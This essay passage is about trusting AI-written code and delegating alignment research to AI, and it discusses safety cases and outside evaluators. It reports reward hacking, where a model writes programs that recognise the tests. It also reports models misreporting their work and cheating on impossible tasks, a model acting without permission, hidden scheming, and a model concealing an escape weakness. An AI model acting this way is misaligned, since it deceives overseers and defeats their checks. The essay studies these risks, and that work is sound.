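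A hostile author is mainly a problem for the oracle's owners, who have to consider adversarial selection, hidden behaviour in trained models and an oracle that withholds its best work. But a large project can have a hostile human author too. In 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems include, because logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long. A contributor had spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust before adding the backdoor. A seed AI with hundreds of contributors, or one that uses code from elsewhere, would be exposed to the same kind of attack, though from an attacker of ordinary human ability.

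The people who write a seed AI may also create a hostile programmer, because a seed AI writes its own successors. If the first version has the wrong goals and understands that its developers would correct them, every later version is the work of an untrusted AI. The advantage of knowing that trusted people wrote the code therefore lasts only while people write it.

A program's size and obscurity depend on its design, whoever wrote it. People who write a small program with a reason for every line can understand it much better than a huge one from an oracle, but they could also insist that the oracle supply a small program. Few members of a team that writes millions of lines over many years will understand more than a fraction of them. The team does have the advantage that somebody once knew why each part was there, but only if they wrote the reasons down.

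People who use an oracle can have an advantage over people who write a seed AI, because the oracle could supply a finished AI that is already capable enough and never rewrites its own code. They would have to verify only that one program, though it would come from a source they can't trust. A seed AI improves itself by definition, so the people who write it need an answer to Löb's theorem, or some other reason to trust the long series of programs it might turn into.

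## AI that is trained, and alignment research done by AI

The participants in the 2010 discussion pictured a seed AI as a program that people write. Today's leading AI models are trained instead. Engineers write a fairly short program that sets up a network of simple arithmetic operations with billions of weights. The program gives the network some text, measures how badly the network predicted the next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more text an enormous number of times.

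A network with a single weight *w* shows how this works. Suppose it multiplies its input by *w*, and the right output for an input of 2 is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the network outputs 2, and its squared error, (2*w* − 6)², is 16. The slope of the error is 4(2*w* − 6) = −16, so raising *w* reduces the error. If the program subtracts 0.05 times the slope from *w* at each step, *w* goes from 1 to 1.8, then to 2.28, and gradually approaches 3. No programmer entered the 3, and a real model's weights come from the same process of repeated adjustment.

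Developers then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more common.

The design of a trained model is therefore obscure even to its makers, though no hostile author produced it. They know how they trained the model and how well it scored, but they can't tell from either how it will behave in situations unlike its training. OpenAI found two faults in its own GPT-6.1 Astra through internal tests, much as a careful buyer might have. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes press reports in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release in September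 2026.

Training can also find gaps in a check when nobody intends it to. Suppose a grader accepts any program that passes ten tests. On a hard problem, the model writes a real solution once in 10,000 attempts, but once in 1,000 attempts it writes a program that recognises the ten tests and prints the expected outputs. About ten out of every eleven rewards then go to cheating, so training makes cheating more common. Developers call this reward hacking. It resembles adversarial selection, except that the training process finds the gaps, not an adversary.

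One precaution is to keep some checks out of training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring programs search this text for signs of misbehaviour. If graders also penalised bad intentions in the text during training, the model might learn to stop writing them down but keep misbehaving. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders entirely, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

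People who train a model still have advantages over people who get a design from an oracle. They can search the training data, compare earlier versions of the model, and retrain it with one thing changed to find the cause of a fault. In Anthropic's auditing game, the teams with the weights and the data found the hidden objective, and the team without them failed. But these advantages depend on people having made, or at least understood, the decisions about training.

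### Who writes the code

AI now does much of the work at the companies that build these models. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared code base in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't show whether Claude also decided what the code should do.

In September Anthropic published another measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" corresponds to level AL4 on Anthropic's scale, and humans still supervise the work. Anthropic reported both figures itself, and it notes that it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

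Neither figure measures how carefully people check what Claude produces. If an AI writes 80% of the code and people still write as much as they did before, there is five times as much code to review. Reviewers must read faster, leave some of it unread, or let another AI read it.

A company in this position writes part of its next model and accepts the rest from an AI. It can rely on its own good intentions for the work its staff did. For the AI's work, it needs either grounds for trusting the AI or a way to check the work that doesn't depend on trust. The sorting of obstacles for a seed AI assumed that people know whether they are writing a system themselves or accepting it from an AI, but a company that mixes human and AI work in every file may find it hard to separate the two.

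### The plan to delegate alignment research

Some alignment researchers want to hand over much more of the work to AI, including the research meant to make AI safe. Leike's 2022 plan was to build an AI just capable and aligned enough to help with alignment research, and then use it to align more capable successors. People would check the AI's work, which Leike expected to be easier than doing the research themselves.

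The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that automating this research is very important and has a real chance of success, though it could fail in many ways. His main reason for attempting it is speed. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he describes a period in which huge numbers of fast AIs make other AIs more capable while slow human researchers do all the safety work. If AI made capability research ten times faster, a year's progress would take about five weeks, which is all the time safety researchers would have to respond to it. Developers would have to severely restrain capabilities, use AI for the safety work too, or hope that the problem turns out to be easy.

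Carlsmith is most optimistic about alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment. Companies will also want AI to do other kinds of science, and market pressure should lead them to find good ways of judging the results. He thinks that by the time they have automated those sciences, they should be able to automate experimental alignment research too, unless scheming AIs specifically sabotage it.

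Carlsmith is less confident about what he calls conceptual research, which is closer to philosophy or to forecasting the distant future. He defines it by how people can evaluate it, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's work on relativity required great conceptual insight, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because astronomers could test its predictions. Nobody can yet test whether an AI with a certain kind of goal will still accept correction when it is far more capable than people, so an argument that it will is conceptual research.

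### A client who can't judge the work

Wentworth rejects the plan to outsource alignment research to an AI because he thinks its users would know too little to benefit from it. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. An expert who wanted to be paid could deliver something that looked right to her.

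Wentworth imagines a comparable mistake with AI. Somebody asks a language model whether people would be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed, and the model replies with whatever text would probably follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is only predicting text and isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss concludes that the answer must be trustworthy. Nobody has lied, but they have all missed that the reply has nothing to do with whether the plan is good.

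Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler than this. More broadly, he argues that the client can't correct a failure by trying again because she doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Better interfaces could prevent some mistakes, but their designers would first have to know which mistakes to prevent. He advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment research to become better at it themselves, since even partial understanding makes them more likely to catch an error.

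A commenter, Jonathan Paulson, objected that this argument proves far too much. Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone alone, and nobody could design a modern airliner alone, yet companies delegate such work all the time. Wentworth replied that delegation usually works because the buyer could have done any single piece of the work, because the product is standardised, or because the real aim is only to keep up appearances. He gave the example of his uncle, who is in the septic business and had hired someone to write an app to track customers. The app was slow and buggy. Fischer pointed out that the uncle had noticed these faults. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle still couldn't tell which developers were competent.

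In the exchange about the app, the uncle could judge the product but not the people who might make it. With enough money, he could have hired several developers and kept the best result. That works for an app because using a bad one exposes its faults and does little harm. But ordering several alignment methods wouldn't help a client who can't tell a good one from a bad one.

Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, listed products that were hard to make but easy to judge. Anyone could see that the Apollo 11 astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home, and an ordinary trial could show that a new vaccine worked. Louis XV had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but no one then had a standard way to tell whether a medicine worked. DirectedEvolution concluded that whether people can trust a solution to alignment depends on whether they have a reliable way to verify alignment, not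 on whether the solution comes from an AI or a person.

This extends to research the claim that the same limit applies to people who build AGI themselves. Wentworth replied that researchers who work on alignment themselves get better at judging other people's proposals, so human work can improve verification along the way. DirectedEvolution largely accepted this. People could also learn by studying an AI's work, but they would learn less from arguments they couldn't follow and would draw false lessons from arguments that misled them.

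A later reviewer of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* defended the idea that validating an idea is easier than generating it. The reviewer argued that if this were mostly false, even someone who had completely solved alignment would fail to convince most of the people who mattered, because they couldn't tell the right solution from a wrong one. The reviewer thought cautious people who moved one step at a time could get some value from alignment research done by AI, provided they had strong guards against deception. Nobody yet knows how to build those guards. A reckless company might ask its own AI about alignment and carry out the reckless plan it proposed.

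Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that developers can only train an AI to do what they can verify. He imagined an AI that proposes a method for aligning a superintelligence and predicts how the early, harmless versions will behave. All the predictions come true, and the method fails only once the system is strong enough to kill everyone. He also pointed out that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano and still couldn't tell who was right, even though both were human and, he thought, honest.

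The long dispute with Christiano is good evidence that people struggle to settle conceptual arguments, which Carlsmith expects to be the hardest to evaluate. It is much weaker evidence about research that ends in a repeatable experiment. The dispute also counts against human research, since people made the arguments that others couldn't judge.

### Why safety has to be inferred

Research delegated to an AI can go wrong even if the AI isn't hostile. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) assume that the AIs doing the research aren't sabotaging it and ask what could still go wrong. All four authors work at Britain's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Irving, helped invent AI debate.

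They consider a series of increasingly capable AI agents. People first confirm that Agent 0 isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of Agent 0 then help people develop and study Agent 1. This work produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. People do less of the research at each stage.

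The assessment must show a low risk and also be calibrated. If developers collected many assessments that put the risk at 1%, about one in a hundred of those agents should turn out to be scheming. If the researchers know they have failed to find a way to align the next agent, they can stop. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the case where the research is wrong but looks convincing and everyone believes it.

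Developers can test whether a model has become more capable, but they can't give a very capable AI the opportunity to do serious harm to see whether it would. They have to rely on proxies, which are things they can measure and hope are related to safety. They might test the AI's honesty, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or try a safety method on a weaker model with a known fault. Someone then has to decide how much each result can be trusted as evidence about the very capable AI.

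Leike distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks, while deciding what the experiment implies about a more capable AI is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably say whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't define one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

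Scientists have often shared beliefs that turned out to be wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists corrected the mistake because they could keep testing the idea, and being wrong in the meantime did little harm. An alignment researcher who is wrong about an AI might discover the mistake only after the AI is deployed.

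That objection is too strong for many faults in today's models. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before release, and the researchers can apply what they learned to the next model. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Their argument applies fully to faults that would appear only when an AI is capable enough to cause a catastrophe or to hide them.

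People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An AI may also make errors that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers will have far more research to read and less time for each piece, and eventually some arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow.

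The study of human feedback by Wen and colleagues gives some experimental support to the point about training. The rest is mostly reasoning about future systems. We can't conclude from it how many serious errors research done by AI would contain, or whether it would contain more than the work of tired and ambitious people.

### Ten papers with the same mistake

Even if each piece of research is sound on its own, people can make mistakes when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an agent has written ten papers, each providing evidence that its successor isn't scheming. The risk of scheming looks very low if the papers are independent, but if they all assume the same theory of how AI agents work and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong.

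Suppose people initially think the successor is as likely to be scheming as not. Suppose also that each paper always clears an honest successor, but clears a scheming one 20% of the time. After one favourable paper, the probability of scheming is 0.2/(1 + 0.2), or about 17%. If the papers' errors are independent, the probability that all ten would clear a scheming successor is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so ten favourable papers would make it almost certain that the successor is honest.

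Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every paper clears a scheming agent. If the theory is right, each paper wrongly clears one about 11% of the time, independently of the others. Each paper on its own is as reliable as before, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 is about 0.2. But the probability that all ten wrongly clear a scheming agent is now just over 10%, so the probability of scheming after ten favourable papers is 0.1/(1 + 0.1), or about 9%.

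| Favourable evidence | Probability that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
| One paper | 1 in 6 |
| Ten independent papers | 1 in 10 million |
| Ten papers that share one theory | 1 in 11 |
| Five papers on each of two unrelated theories | 1 in 100 |

Someone who treated the ten papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost a million. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would leave the risk at 1 in 11. To get it down to 0.1%, the researchers would have to be about 99.9% sure of the theory. Splitting the same ten papers between two theories that are unlikely to fail together helps much more, as the last row of the table shows.

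Research done by AI may contain more shared errors than research done by humans, because many copies of one agent have the same weights and training data. Human reviewers also share biases. Some connections between papers are obvious, such as the use of the same tool, but comparing papers in pairs can miss others. For instance, three tests might each miss a scheming agent half the time. The first two are independent, and the third misses the agent exactly when the first two give the same result. Any two of the tests then look independent, but all three miss the agent a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth for three fully independent tests.

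If people rely on a few decisive papers chosen by an agent, they have to trust its judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead having an agent design a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. Developers could score the new studies by how well a second agent predicts the original conclusions from them alone. People would then have much less to read, but a mistake that ran through all the original research could survive in the new studies.

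Debate and similar methods don't yet solve the problem of combining evidence, because they usually assume that the answers to smaller questions fit together by simple logic. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other in ways nobody fully knows. Some of the smaller questions also remain fuzzy, such as how much we can learn about a real model from an experiment on a deliberately flawed one.

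The other option is to train agents on tasks that people can score and hope that the ability carries over. For example, researchers who want an agent to design better honesty tests might train it to predict the results of existing ones. But the training would only teach it about the tests they already have. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent could score well and design equally misleading tests, and its trainers couldn't tell.

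Bowkis and colleagues propose to study these methods on questions where someone already knows the answer. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work that experts can grade, or agents could continue a finished research project whose outcome they haven't seen. In another experiment, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with help from other agents. This would give the first real measurements of how many errors get past review, at least for errors that today's models can hide.

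### Measured targets and matters of judgement

AI agents already work on alignment problems that have a number to improve. One such number comes from a 2023 experiment by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who had a weak model teach a stronger one. It stood in for people who will have to supervise AI that knows more than they do. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovered:

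(strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model).

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 72% after learning from it but would have got 80% after learning from correct answers, the recovered share of the gap is 12/20, or 60%. According to Bowkis and colleagues, agents have been optimising against measures like this in 2026. A computer can calculate the score, so nobody has to trust the agent to report it. People still have to judge whether a method that works on questions with known answers will also work on questions whose answers no one knows. If agents begin to invent the measures as well, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

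Agents do much worse when people judge their results as research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents that used Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished studies for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original studies rejected both results. Repeating one study with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result.

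Two studies are too few to show how often agents fail. Even if agents produced acceptable research half the time, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. The kind of work they failed at is more informative. The agents succeeded at the part a computer can test and failed at the part that needed expert judgement. The judges were unusually well placed to assess the work because they had studied the same questions themselves. People who check an AI's research on a problem that nobody has studied won't have that advantage.

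Current models also misreport their work, especially when they can't do the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These failures were easy to detect because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. With an open research question, people often wouldn't know whether a claimed success was possible.

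### Safety cases before training

Developers who can't prove that a model is safe now offer a written argument called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Other industries with dangerous products have long used safety cases. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases for AI, thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It wants a clear, checkable argument that ideally puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and it expects a full safety case to run to hundreds of pages.

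In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed requiring such documents before any large reinforcement learning run starts or continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only training, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

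The argument has to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, confines it, and monitors it. For example, developers should keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The training run should stop automatically if no one responds to a serious alarm in time.

OpenAI's own staff do most of the checking. According to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone other than the case's author looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The veto makes false acceptances less likely and false rejections more likely, which is sensible when a false acceptance would do so much more harm. But the leaders all read the same documents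 and work for a company that wants to release models, so their mistakes won't be independent.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was still relying mainly on confinement and monitoring during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. The company cuts the training computers off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a good test for accidental weaknesses, but a model with its own goal of escaping could find a weakness and not report it.

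On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to check part of this work, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

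Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in use inside the company, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims are only as convincing as the fourth allows, because if a model could subvert its developers without leaving detectable reasoning, the tests and the record of internal use might both show nothing.

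The assessors also see less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in September when he promised them "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She said interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. Interviews could therefore help with questions nobody thought to ask, which a written safety case cannot cover on its own.

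OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential material, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers that it did.
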